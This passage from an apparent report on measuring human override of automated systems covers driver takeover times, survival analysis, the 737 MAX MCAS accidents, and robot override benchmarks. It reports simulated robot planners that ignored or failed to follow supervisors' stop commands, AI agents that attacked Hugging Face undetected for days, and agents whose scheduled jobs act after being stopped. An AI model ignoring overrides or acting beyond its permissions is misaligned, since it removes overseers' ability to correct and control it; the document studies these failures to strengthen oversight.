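Li and colleagues tested how much time drivers would have to take over in two commercially available cars with level 2 automation. The tests took place on a closed track in Chengdu, China, with two experienced drivers on board who knew the procedure. In one set of tests, the cars entered curves at 60 to 120 km/h. In the other, they approached stationary objects, including a parked car, an overturned car, a pedestrian dummy and a cardboard box.

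Neither car issued a takeover request. When a car couldn't hold the curve, it sounded a lane-departure warning about half a second before leaving the lane (0.56 seconds on average over three tests for one car, and 0.47 seconds in a single test for the other). Whenever the warning sounded, the car's lane-keeping functions also switched off. Even the manufacturers' drivers, who averaged 1.14 seconds, would usually have been too late.

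Li and colleagues conclude that drivers need at least 1.87 seconds to take over steering and 4.12 seconds to take over braking, but these minimums don't follow from the tests. Both start from 1.40 seconds, the average time left before a collision when the test drivers took over from a car that hadn't recognised an object. The drivers were told to wait until 2 seconds or less remained, so this average mostly reflects the instructions. Li and colleagues got 1.87 by adding the 0.47 seconds of warning that one of the cars had given, which doesn't measure how long a driver needs. They got 4.12 by adding Zhang and colleagues' 2.72 seconds, which is an average, so many drivers would need longer.

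The object tests also produced silent failures. Neither car recognised the overturned car, the traffic cone or the cardboard box, and one also missed the parked car. ISO expects level 3 systems to recognise all their limits and ask the driver to take over, but drivers of level 2 cars have no such assurance.

An experimenter who causes a silent failure knows when it began, but investigators of a road crash have to work that out afterwards. In a second crash that Li and colleagues describe, in December 2022, a car with driver assistance drove towards a construction zone on an urban expressway. The car was 250 metres from the zone 10 seconds before the collision, and the driver took control 1.49 seconds before impact. He may have taken eight seconds to react to a construction zone that he could see, or one second to react after realising that the car wasn't going to stop. Both fit the timeline,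 which records what the car did but not what the driver noticed.

### Why the average hides the slow drivers

A safe design has to allow for people who are slower than average. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are typically *right-skewed*, meaning most drivers take over quickly while a few take much longer. This is because nobody can react in less than zero seconds, but a driver who is asleep or absorbed in a film may take ten or twenty.

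The *lognormal distribution* is a common model for data like these. The logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, which rules out negative values and produces a long tail of slow responses. An analyst can calculate its two parameters from the mean and the standard deviation (SD):

> σ² = ln(1 + SD²/mean²)  and  μ = ln(mean) − σ²/2

For example, suppose drivers' times follow a lognormal distribution with a mean of 2.72 seconds and an assumed SD of 1.5 seconds between individuals. Then σ is about 0.515 and μ about 0.868. The median is e^μ, or 2.4 seconds, and about 7.5% of drivers take more than 5 seconds. The 99th percentile is e^(μ + 2.326σ), or 7.9 seconds, which is nearly three times the mean.

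The result depends on the assumed SD. Liang and colleagues list means and SDs for 28 conditions from three experiments, in which the SD ranges from 26% to 61% of the mean. The SD of 1.5 seconds assumed here is 55% of the mean, towards the upper end of that range. With an SD of 1 second, only 3% of drivers would take more than 5 seconds, and the 99th percentile would be 5.8 seconds.

Estimates of the slowest reactions also depend on the shape of the distribution. Takeover times are usually skewed, but in *ViE-Take*, a dataset on drivers' emotions and takeovers, the times until participants pressed a button on the steering wheel followed a bell curve. A bell curve with a mean of 2.72 seconds and an SD of 1.5 would put the 99th percentile at 6.2 seconds, instead of the 7.9 from a skewed distribution. But it can't be right for those figures, because it would also have 3.5% of drivers reacting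 before the request. Researchers can't tell which shape fits from averages alone, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues ask them to publish the time of every takeover.

### Drivers who never react

Some drivers don't override before the car reaches the obstacle, so they have no takeover time and the reported averages omit them. Zhang and colleagues note that this makes the averages too low. It can also make a dangerous system look good, because a shorter time budget removes more slow drivers from the calculation.

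When observation ends before a person overrides the machine, statisticians call the case a *censored observation*, and only a minimum time to override is known. In an extreme example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty still hadn't overridden its malfunctioning navigation system when the ship ran aground more than a day after the malfunction. An average that left the crew out, or treated the grounding as the moment they acted, would understate how long people take to override a machine.

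*Survival analysis* handles these cases properly. Medical researchers developed many of its methods to study how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a trial. Here, a person "survives" until she overrides the machine. The *survival curve* gives the share of people who still haven't overridden it after a given time. Analysts usually estimate the curve with the Kaplan–Meier method, published in 1958. Each time someone overrides, they multiply the curve's current value by the share of people still under observation who did not override at that moment.

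Suppose ten drivers approach an obstacle that they will reach in 8 seconds. Seven take over, after 1.6, 1.9, 2.2, 2.5, 3.4, 4.4 and 5.0 seconds. An eighth driver's trial ends after 4 seconds because the simulator fails. The other two drivers hit the obstacle without reacting.

| Time | Drivers still under observation | What happens | Share who haven't yet overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 s | 10 | one takes over | 90% |
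| 1.9 s | 9 | one takes over | 80% |
| 2.2 s | 8 | one takes over | 70% |
| 2.5 s | 7 | one takes over | 60% |
| 3.4 s | 6 | one takes over | 50% |
| 4.0 s | 5 | the simulator crashes | 50% |
| 4.4 s | 4 | one takes over | 50% × 3/4 = 37.5% |
| 5.0 s | 3 | one takes over | 37.5% × 2/3 = 25% |
| 8.0 s | 2 | two hit the obstacle | 25% |

The survival curve shows that an estimated 25% of drivers wouldn't have acted within the 8 seconds available. The average that a conventional report would give, 3.0 seconds, hides this because it covers only the seven takeovers. The curve also gives a median of 3.4 seconds for all drivers, including those who never reacted. We can't calculate a mean for all of them without guessing how long the last two would have taken.

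The method assumes that observation ends for reasons unrelated to how slow the person is. That's reasonable when the simulator crashes, but not when the car brakes by itself whenever the driver is late. The censored drivers are then the slow ones, and the curve will make drivers look faster than they are. Analysts should report how often the machine or another person stepped in first, instead of treating those cases as random interruptions.

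### How much time is enough?

Whether 3 seconds is fast enough depends on the time budget. The *safety margin* is what remains of it:

> safety margin = time budget − time the human takes − time the machine takes to yield

The time budget, the driver's response time and the machine's handover delay all have to refer to the same starting event. With a 7-second budget, a driver who takes 2.7 seconds and a car that needs half a second to hand over control, the margin is 3.8 seconds. For the driver at the 99th percentile of the lognormal example, who takes 7.9 seconds, the margin is −1.4 seconds, so her override comes too late. About 2.6% of drivers in that example would have a negative margin, even though the average margin looks generous. The machine's delay is easy to forget, but ISO allows for systems that postpone the handover to establish safe conditions for manual driving.

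A time budget can also overstate how long a driver has to respond. Zhang and colleagues recorded budgets up to the collision, but a driver has to brake well before that. A car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 48 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 1.7 seconds, so a 7-second budget leaves the driver only 5.3 seconds to start braking in time to prevent the collision.

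Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles from 2010 to 2025 and found recommendations of 5 to 15 seconds' notice before a driver has to take over from an automated car. Seven seconds is a common choice for distracted drivers, but some of the studies they reviewed found it too short for most drivers in real conditions. The recommendations differ partly because the researchers had different goals. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one study in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' notice but most safely with 7, and another in which they understood the traffic around them best with 16 to 30.

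UN Regulation No. 157, which covers the approval of level 3 automated lane-keeping systems, sets a minimum time for the transition. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must wait at least 10 seconds before starting its own emergency procedure, such as slowing to a stop, unless it has a severe fault. In the lognormal example, about one driver in 370 would still not have reacted by then. Across a large fleet, that would be a lot of cases if the cars had no fallback of their own.

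These percentages only illustrate the method. They aren't a sound basis for choosing a time budget, because crashes depend on the extreme end of the distribution, where the lognormal curve is a guess. Zhang and colleagues say their results can't establish what budget is safe. They give the example of a driver who has fallen asleep at the wheel, a case that an average of alert volunteers doesn't cover, however large the sample.

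Giving everyone a minute to take over sometimes works. Older participants in one experiment preferred 45 seconds to 15. EE World, a trade publication, reports on an experiment in which drivers under no pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, so a long time budget would let the slowest take over at their own pace. But Liang and colleagues point out that drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm because nothing on the road explains it yet. They expect outcomes to improve as the budget grows beyond the time the driver needs, then worsen once it becomes unnecessarily long. They describe this pattern only qualitatively, so it doesn't show where the best budget lies.

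The car also can't give more notice than its sensors allow. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index* calculates the time budget by taking the distance to the hazard, subtracting the distance the car has to keep from it, and dividing the rest by the car's speed. If 170 metres remain after the subtraction, the driver has 8.5 seconds at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and 5.7 seconds at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). Better sensors would therefore help drivers who are slow to take over more directly than a louder alarm would.

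Liang and colleagues propose that cars adapt the budget to the driver by predicting her takeover time and adding a *takeover buffer*. They subtracted average takeover times from the budgets researchers had suggested and found a mean buffer of 6 seconds, for a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They infer that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. But this calculation only describes researchers' recommendations, which were based on different tests and criteria of success. One of the studies they cite tested buffers directly and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below a preset rate.

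An adaptive budget requires an accurate prediction, before the request goes out, of how long the driver will need. If the prediction is too short, a driver who needs more time gets less. Wu and colleagues found that researchers have trained most prediction models on simulator data, and that it's uncertain how well they would work on real roads. The buffer would have to cover both that uncertainty and the driver's first few seconds back at the wheel, when her control may still be unsteady.

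### When noticing takes longest

A takeover request alerts the driver that something needs her attention, but she still has to look up, understand the situation and act. Without an alarm, noticing the problem can take far longer than all those steps combined. The Royal Majesty's crew could have corrected their course in minutes if they had known it was wrong.

In the failed AI agent runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the first visible symptom typically appeared long after the fault. Someone supervising an agent who presses stop a second after the symptom appears has reacted quickly, but most of the damage may already have happened.

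People can take days to learn that a machine needs to be overridden. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to its August 2026 incident report, OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, concluded on 20 July that the agents were probably its own, nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. Even if someone at OpenAI could have stopped the agents within a second of learning about them, the attack was already over.

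The starting point of the measurement matters much more here than in a car. The time to override could be one second if measured from when the operator learns of the problem, but is at least nine days if measured from when the agents begin their attack. An organisation that publishes only the first figure is reporting how quickly its staff act once they know of a problem. To distinguish slow detection from slow response, it would need to record when the error began, when somebody noticed it and when somebody acted, and then report the two intervals separately. It will often have to search the logs afterwards to find when the error began, because a machine can fail without raising an alert.

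## Does the override work, and when has the system recovered?

Time to override is measured up to the moment the human acts. If a developer presses stop four seconds after an AI agent starts deleting the wrong files, her time to override is four seconds, even if the agent keeps deleting for another minute. An override works only if the machine registers the command, complies soon enough and doesn't start again by itself. Even after the machine stops, a car may still be swerving or a folder may still be empty, so recovery needs its own measures.

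### From the human's act to the machine's response

Suppose warehouse staff send 100 stop commands to their robots in a year:

| Stage | Overrides that get this far | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Staff send the command | 100 | |
| The robot registers it | 96 | 96% |
| The robot stops | 93 | 97% |
| It stops before the deadline | 88 | 95% |
| It stays stopped until someone restarts it | 82 | 93% |

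No stage loses more than 7% of the commands, but 18 of the 100 overrides fail. An override ratio based on the staff's log would count all 100 even if the robots had never stopped. The robots' log would contain only 96, because a robot can't record a command that never reached it. Staff would have to compare the two logs to find the missing four.

The *stopping delay* is the time from the human's act to the machine's last action under its own control. A robot travelling at 2 metres per second that takes half a second to register the stop command, then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, covers 1 metre before it starts braking and another before it stops. An AI agent that issues 30 commands a minute and stops 20 seconds after the human's act carries out about ten more commands in that time. This delay is easier to test than a human's reaction time, since staff can send stop commands at any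 time. Tests should include busy periods, when a program may have to finish a slow operation before it responds.

A robot arm that loses power while holding something heavy may drop it, so the fastest stop isn't always the safest. Engineers need to specify a safe stop for each task, such as lowering the load before cutting power, and measure how long the system takes to reach it.

### Testing whether robots respond

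*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, April 2026) is a benchmark, or standard set of tests, for how well people can control a robot. It includes 25 episodes that test human override in a simulated home. Midway through a task, a simulated supervisor tells the robot to stop, changes the limits on what it may do, or ends a chain of actions.

The test has four metrics. The detection rate is the share of overrides that the robot registers, and the compliance rate is the share that it follows. Response latency is how long the robot takes to respond. The integrity rate has no published formula, but it seems to reflect one of the test's stated aims, that the robot's record of its task stays consistent through the interruption.

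Qin and colleagues compared four planning programs. The first picks whichever action looks most feasible, the second plans only to complete the task, and the third writes its own control code as it runs. The fourth is the second program with an added control layer that checks permissions and monitors for overrides.

| Planner | Detection | Compliance | Latency | Integrity | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
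| Feasibility-based | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Task-only | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Code-writing | 56% | 40% | 0.84 | 100% | 92% |
| Task-only with control layer | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 100% | 52% |

The first two planners never responded to the supervisor, yet they have perfect scores for latency, integrity and task success. Qin and colleagues say these planners score full integrity "by design" because they have no structure for handling overrides. A robot that ignores an override can't leave its task half-changed, so its integrity score stays perfect. All four planners scored 100% on integrity, so the metric didn't distinguish between them.

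The zero latency is just as misleading. It presumably stands for "no response", but a supervisor whose robot never stops is waiting indefinitely. These episodes are censored observations, because they ended before the robot responded. Latency and integrity would make more sense if they were calculated only for overrides the robot followed and reported next to the compliance rate. The first two planners would then have no latency or integrity score.

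The code-writing planner's average latency may also be too low because it counts each missed override as zero. If so, the reported latency of 0.84, divided by the detection rate of 0.56, means the planner took 1.5 units to detect an override, three times as long as the planner with the control layer. Qin and colleagues don't state the unit or explain how they treated missed overrides, so this is only a guess. The planner also detected 14 of the 25 overrides but followed only 10, so it didn't follow at least four of the overrides it detected.

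Task success is a poor measure of whether an override works, because a robot that follows an order to stop will often leave its task unfinished. The planner with the control layer completed only 52% of its tasks, partly because it did what the supervisor asked.

The perfect compliance score comes from only 25 episodes, which by the rule of three is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%. The feasibility-based and code-writing planners are simplified imitations of published systems, and the results largely follow from how the team built them. For example, a planner with no means of detecting overrides was bound to score zero. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the benchmark predicts how well people can control robots in real use.

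*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, tested an approval gate in a simulated workspace shared with people. The robot needed human approval for medium- and high-risk actions. The gate blocked every unapproved request, and without it every such request went ahead. The simulation drew the approvals at random, with no human taking part, so the test shows that the gate follows the signal it receives, but not whether a person would send the right signal or send it in time. The test also provides little evidence about stopping delay, since the gate acts before the robot moves.

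### Overriding the same system more than 20 times

In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the override took effect but did not last. An automatic function called MCAS was designed to push the nose down when it was too high relative to the airflow, by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. On both flights, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered it.

Each MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over almost ten seconds. A pilot could interrupt it with a switch on the control wheel that moved the stabiliser back. But five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS could activate again if the sensor reading was still too high.

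Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The 2019 final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, describes how the crew countered MCAS more than 20 times. The captain's trim commands largely cancelled its effect, but after the first officer took over the controls, his commands were too short to do so. The stabiliser moved further towards nose-down until the crew could no longer hold the aircraft up.

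An override ratio for most of that flight would be close to 100%, and the aircraft responded to each command. The danger would show up in how long each override lasted before the machine resumed and how often the crew had to repeat it. Twenty overrides of one persistent fault are much more worrying than single overrides of 20 different faults.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction like this within three seconds. According to the KNKT, the crew of Flight 610 took about eight seconds to respond to the first activation, as did the crew who had flown the same aircraft the day before. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House Transportation Committee, 2020) puts the assumption in federal guidelines at four seconds, and reports that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the outcome as catastrophic.

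Boeing's testing of its assumption was part of the problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, found that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the sensor failure behind it. The test pilots therefore didn't face the stall warning and the conflicting airspeed and altitude alerts that the failure caused in flight. Even an accurate response time would have described only the first override, and the crew of Flight 610 needed more than 20 overrides.

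The crew could have overridden MCAS for good with two switches that cut power to the stabiliser motor. The previous day's crew used them and landed safely. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 also used them in March 2019, according to Ethiopia's preliminary accident report (2019), and MCAS could no longer move the stabiliser. But the aircraft was already badly out of balance, and the first officer reported that the manual wheel for correcting it wasn't working.

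The flight recorder shows the crew using the electric controls again about two and a half minutes later, so they had apparently restored the power. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and the crash killed all 157 people on board. The crew had stopped MCAS but had not recovered from what it had already done, and restoring the power reactivated it with the fault still present.

### When is a driver back in control?

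*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, a simulator study of 540 takeovers, measured how long drivers took to start driving. It reports an average of 7 seconds to "regain control", but the timing stopped as soon as the driver's use of a pedal or the wheel passed the usual thresholds. The driver could still have been weaving a few seconds later, so the average doesn't show how long recovery took.

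A long gap between pressing the takeover button and that first input isn't necessarily a bad sign either. The drivers were following another car on a straight road, and they took 5.29 seconds when it kept a steady speed but 2.7 seconds when it braked hard. Some of the slowest drivers probably saw that they didn't need to do anything yet.

Steady driving takes much longer to return. In *Transition to Manual*, Merat and colleagues (2014) had drivers in a simulator resume control from a highly automated car. In one condition the automation switched off at regular intervals, and in the other after the driver had looked away from the road for some time. Drivers steered more steadily when the switch-off was predictable, but in both conditions they took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane, long enough to travel more than a kilometre at 110 km/h.

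*Time to stable control* requires a definition of "stable". A car weaving from side to side crosses the middle of its lane every few seconds, so a single good position doesn't show that the driver has settled. Researchers need to choose a range and a minimum time within it, such as ten seconds of steering no more variable than the driver's usual manual driving. The baseline is the driver's own driving because some people always weave a little. A longer minimum time makes the same driver appear to recover later.

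*Lane deviation*, the distance from the centre of the lane, is a natural measure when the driver should stay in her lane, but it means less when she has to leave it. Li, Xuan and Li (2023), in *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, had 40 drivers in a simulator steer around a vehicle blocking their lane. The average maximum deviation was between 3.61 and 4.01 metres in all four scenarios. The lanes were 3.5 metres wide, so most of that was the lane change the drivers were supposed to make. The rate of steering corrections distinguished the scenarios better, rising from 8.9 per minute in the easiest to 14.6 in the hardest.

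*Minimum time to collision* measures how close the driver came to a crash. At any moment, the time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. With a gap of 30 metres closing at 10 metres per second, it's 3 seconds. The minimum is the lowest value during the takeover, and zero means a crash.

In the 360 runs of the 540-takeover study where the vehicle ahead braked, the median minimum was 1.44 seconds. More than half of these runs therefore fell below the 1.5-second threshold for high risk, and 12 runs ended in a collision. An average takeover time would not show these outcomes. But the measure covered only the vehicle ahead, so a driver who swerved into a car beside her could still have scored well.

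*Peak acceleration*, including braking and sideways acceleration, measures how violent the manoeuvre was. A high value often means the driver acted late or overreacted, although hard braking is sometimes the correct response. A low value alone doesn't show success, because a driver who hits an obstacle without braking has a very low peak until the impact.

Drivers also have to regain awareness of the traffic around them. Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, tested this after a demanding takeover in a simulator. A stationary vehicle blocked the lane while two faster vehicles approached from behind in the next lane. Participants then marked on a picture which vehicles they had noticed and whether each was faster or slower than their own, scoring a point for each of the three they got right.

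Of the 113 drivers analysed, the 63 who avoided a collision had higher awareness scores than the 50 who crashed. The evidence is fairly weak, with a p-value of 0.04 and no correction for the many other comparisons in the study. Measuring awareness after the drive could also hide part of the difference, since a driver who hit a car she hadn't noticed would know about it by the time she saw the picture.

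The collision rate depends on which participants are included. Schnebelen and colleagues excluded five more participants because of technical problems or improper takeovers, such as losing control of the vehicle or not responding. The published figures imply that 44% of the remaining drivers crashed. If all five exclusions were failed takeovers, the share who failed would be 47%. Li and colleagues excluded every run that ended in a collision, so their averages cover only runs without one.

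The last possible endpoint is a *safe return to automation*. Li and colleagues ended their measurement when drivers switched the automation back on, which they were supposed to do as soon as they had returned to their lane. After returning, drivers waited an average of 2.9 seconds in the easiest scenario and 7.2 seconds in the hardest. Li and colleagues suggest that stress and reduced trust made drivers wait longer. Heavy traffic could also explain part of the delay, since drivers were still getting back up to speed.

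Switching the automation back on is easy to time, but the timing doesn't show whether it was safe. It is safe only if the condition that triggered the takeover is gone. A driver who reactivates the system halfway through a construction zone may have to take over again almost immediately, and a study that stops measuring at reactivation would count this as a full recovery.

### Why a faster takeover can be worse

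Li and colleagues varied the traffic and the time budget (5 or 3 seconds). They split each takeover into three phases: reaction, which ended with the button press; control, which ended with the return to the original lane; and recovery, which ended with the return to automation.

| Traffic | Time budget | Reaction | Control | Recovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 5 s | 1.10 s | 6.92 s | 2.87 s | 10.89 s |
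| Light | 3 s | 0.94 s | 7.60 s | 4.44 s | 12.98 s |
| Heavy | 5 s | 1.03 s | 8.77 s | 4.54 s | 14.34 s |
| Heavy | 3 s | 0.88 s | 9.67 s | 7.19 s | 17.74 s |

With the shorter budget, drivers reacted about 0.15 seconds faster, but they then took 2.3 seconds longer to finish the other two phases in light traffic and 3.6 seconds longer in heavy traffic. Measuring only reaction time would make the shorter budget look better.

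The shorter time budget also put the car closer to the obstacle when the warning came, which makes any manoeuvre harder, so the quick reaction didn't necessarily cause the slow recovery. Urgency can make drivers react faster and also make their situation more dangerous, so fast takeovers will look dangerous even if reacting quickly does no harm.

The 540-takeover study separates the two effects to some extent. When the vehicle ahead braked harder, drivers acted sooner, but their odds of a high-risk takeover were 2.8 times as high. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) When the statistical model held braking and following distance constant, each additional second between the button press and the first real input multiplied the odds of high risk by 1.24 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.45).

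Drivers whose first response was to brake had about one-fifth the odds of high risk compared with those who steered or accelerated. In the model, braking first lowered those odds as much as acting seven seconds sooner. That's partly because the car ahead was slowing down in the driver's own lane, so braking was nearly always a good choice.

Reacting quickly is more likely to do harm when the right action isn't obvious. In the experiment by Schnebelen and colleagues, a driver who swerved at once would miss the stationary vehicle but could steer into the path of one of two faster vehicles. Most of the drivers who crashed hit the first of these. Of the 63 who avoided a collision, 41 stopped or slowed down a lot and changed lanes only after both had passed, while the other 22 merged between them.

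Waiting wasn't enough, though, because the first faster vehicle was in the driver's blind spot three seconds after the takeover request. She had to check the mirror in the first few seconds. Schnebelen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a harder secondary task made takeovers worse without changing how quickly drivers put their hands back on the wheel, so drivers can do this before they understand the traffic.

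The price of an extra second to look around depends on when the driver takes it. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h, 7 seconds from a stationary obstacle. If *v* is its speed, *d* the distance to the obstacle and *t* the delay before braking, the constant deceleration needed to stop just in time is:

> deceleration = v² ÷ 2(d − vt)

| Delay before braking | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|
| 2 s | 2.8 m/s² |
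| 3 s | 3.5 m/s² |
| 4 s | 4.6 m/s² |
| 5 s | 6.9 m/s² |

Waiting 3 seconds instead of 2 raises the required deceleration by 0.7 metres per second squared, which means pressing the brake slightly harder. Waiting 5 seconds instead of 4 raises it by 2.3 and brings the car close to the limit of hard braking on a dry road. Taking a second to check the mirrors therefore makes little difference early on, but the same delay later can cause the crash. A driver can also brake gently while she looks, which gives her more time without committing her to a lane.

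Takeover time needs to be reported with a measure of quality from the same takeovers, because separate averages can't show whether the drivers who took over fastest were the ones who crashed. A manufacturer could group takeovers by takeover time within each type of situation and report the share of each group that ended in a collision or near miss. If that share is higher in the fastest group than in the middle one in comparable situations, drivers may be acting before they understand what's happening.

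### Recovery after software has acted

A driver who is back to steady driving after a swerve has usually recovered, because a swerve that hits nothing has no lasting effects. But a software agent's actions can still cause harm after the agent is idle and its supervisor is fully informed. Deleted files may still be missing, and customers may be reading emails that the agent should never have sent. Recovery then requires stopping further action, reversing the effects that can be reversed, and counting the rest.

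*Stopping further action* includes stopping anything the agent has already set in motion, such as other programs, queued emails or jobs scheduled for later. If a developer stops the agent at 4 p.m. and a job it scheduled deletes a database at midnight, the stopping delay is eight hours. The measurement should run until the last action by the agent or anything it set in motion, so someone has to look for these programs, emails and jobs before declaring that the agent has stopped.

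*Reversing the effects* requires a list of them. Suppose the agent deleted 40 files, changed 7 settings and sent 3 emails before it stopped. Within two hours, staff restore 38 files from last night's backup and reset all the settings. The other two files were created this morning, so no backup has them, and the emails have already arrived. Staff have reversed 45 of the 50 effects, or 90%.

They could also claim 100% by dividing the 45 by the number of reversible effects. That figure shows that staff did all they could, but it leaves out the permanent damage. Even the 90% treats every effect alike, although an email that discloses a patient's diagnosis is far worse than a lost draft. Listing the five permanent effects individually makes more sense. An apology to the patient may reduce the harm, but it doesn't reverse the disclosure, so the email shouldn't count as reversed.

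In this example, recovery takes two hours if an acceptable condition means that staff have undone everything they can. If it means the condition before the agent started, the system will never recover, and an average of completed recoveries would omit this case. A report could give both the two hours staff took to complete the possible repairs and the five permanent effects. Staff should check the repairs independently, because an agent's message that it has restored a file doesn't prove that the file is the right version.

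*Harnessing Embodied Agents* shows how much a recovery rate depends on the definition of recovery. Its control framework for a simulated robot recovered from 90.7% of the failures that the researchers introduced, but the success rate for rollback, which returns the robot to an earlier safe state, was only 53.3%. The framework could also recover in other ways, such as retrying the action or switching to a dedicated recovery routine. A manufacturer that published only the 90.7% would be reporting how often the robot got past a failure, but not how often it could return to an earlier safe state.

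The 53.3% also combines different kinds of failure. Some of the robot's skills don't support rollback. One of these, inspecting an area, leaves nothing to undo. For skills that do support it, about 88% to 92% of rollback attempts succeeded. Qin and colleagues note that a failed rollback on a physical robot often means that the arm can't return to a safe position. A useful report would separate actions that needed no reversal from those that needed one and didn't get it.

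In the same framework, each skill's description states in advance whether the skill supports rollback. Office software could do the same for its commands, marking a file deletion as reversible if a backup exists and an email as permanent once sent. Supervisors would then know which actions they can correct afterwards. An override of a permanent action has to take effect before the action does, through an approval gate or a delay before sending.

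## Were the overrides right?

An override can take effect immediately, last as long as needed and still be a mistake. A warehouse worker who stops a robot that is about to hit a colleague leaves the same log entry as one who stops a robot that is working properly. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether the machine was working correctly, which the log doesn't record.

### Four outcomes

The machine's output is right or wrong, and the human follows or overrides it. That gives four outcomes, which Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, analyse for yes-or-no decisions:

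| | Human follows | Human overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | Final decision right | Final decision wrong (false override) |
| Machine wrong | Final decision wrong (missed error) | Final decision right (catch) |

The *catch rate* is the share of the machine's errors that the human overrides, so it uses only the bottom row. The *false override rate* is the share of the machine's correct outputs that the human overrides, so it uses only the top row. The override ratio mixes the two. Among all outputs, the share that are wrong and overridden is the error rate times the catch rate. The share that are right and overridden is the rest of the outputs times the false override rate. Adding them gives:

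> override ratio = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false override rate

Very different reviewers can therefore have the same ratio. Suppose a machine produces 2,000 yes-or-no outputs, 100 of them wrong, and two reviewers each check all 2,000.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 80 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Right outputs overridden | 20 of 1,900 | 95 of 1,900 |
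| Catch rate | 80% | 5% |
| False override rate | about 1% | 5% |
| Override ratio | 5% | 5% |
| Final accuracy | 98% | 90.5% |

For A, the two terms of the formula are 4% and 1%, and for B they are 0.25% and 4.75%. The machine alone would be right 95% of the time. A's overrides raise that accuracy and B's lower it. B overrides right and wrong outputs at the same rate, as she would on average if she picked 100 outputs at random.

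Overriding a yes-or-no output raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right, because each right override adds a correct decision and each false one removes a correct decision. With more than two options, the required share is higher because an override can replace one wrong answer with another, as when a doctor rejects a wrong diagnosis but makes a different wrong one.

As the machine improves, a reviewer must also be more accurate to add value, because there are fewer errors to catch. Suppose an update cuts the machine's errors from 100 to 20 in 2,000 outputs, and reviewer A keeps the same catch rate and false override rate. She now catches 16 errors but overrides about 21 correct outputs. Final accuracy is about 98.8%, slightly below the 99% the machine would achieve alone.

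### What the ratio can still rule out

An organisation that knows the machine's error rate can be sure that overriding lowered accuracy if the override ratio is more than twice that rate. Even a reviewer who caught every error would then have made more false overrides than catches. For a machine that is wrong 5% of the time, the threshold is an override ratio of 10%.

The same override rate can lead to very different final accuracy, depending on which recommendations the human overrides. Schoeffer and colleagues take a machine that is right 70% of the time and a human who overrides 30% of its recommendations. If she overrides exactly the wrong ones, final accuracy is 100%. If she overrides only correct ones, it is 40%. If she can't tell right from wrong at all, she can expect 58%, which is worse than leaving the machine alone. They prove more generally that when a machine is better than chance,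 overriding it without any ability to spot its errors never raises expected accuracy.

Accuracy alone doesn't show what reviewers are doing either. In another of their hypothetical cases, also with a 70% accurate machine, people start out following half of the recommendations and are right half of the time. One type of explanation makes them override 70% of the recommendations, including every wrong one. A second type makes them override only 10%, all of which were correct recommendations. Final accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, so a manager who looked only at accuracy would miss the difference and consider the explanations equally good.

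For yes-or-no decisions, the error rate, the override ratio and the final accuracy are enough to work out the rest. The share of all outputs that were rightly overridden is half the sum of the override ratio and the change in accuracy. For reviewer A, this is (5% + 3%) ÷ 2 = 4%, or 80 outputs, and for reviewer B it is (5% − 4.5%) ÷ 2 = 0.25%, or 5 outputs.

Accuracy is also limited, because it gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose a machine clears 2,000 head scans and a radiologist overrides it on 100 of them, finding 10 haemorrhages and recalling 90 healthy people. Accuracy falls by 4 points, but most patients would probably accept nine needless recalls for each haemorrhage found. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and by that standard the radiologist may be doing well. An organisation that uses this standard has to say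 how many false overrides it would accept for each correct one, preferably before it sees the results.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers use the term *appropriate reliance* for following a machine when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The catch rate and false override rate measure this directly, but they don't measure how the advice affected the person's judgement. Someone who follows correct advice may have recognised that it was correct, or may already have had the same answer in mind.

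Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate these cases by asking people for an answer before showing them the advice. They then use only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ, and calculate two rates:

> relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the advice right

> relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right and the advice wrong

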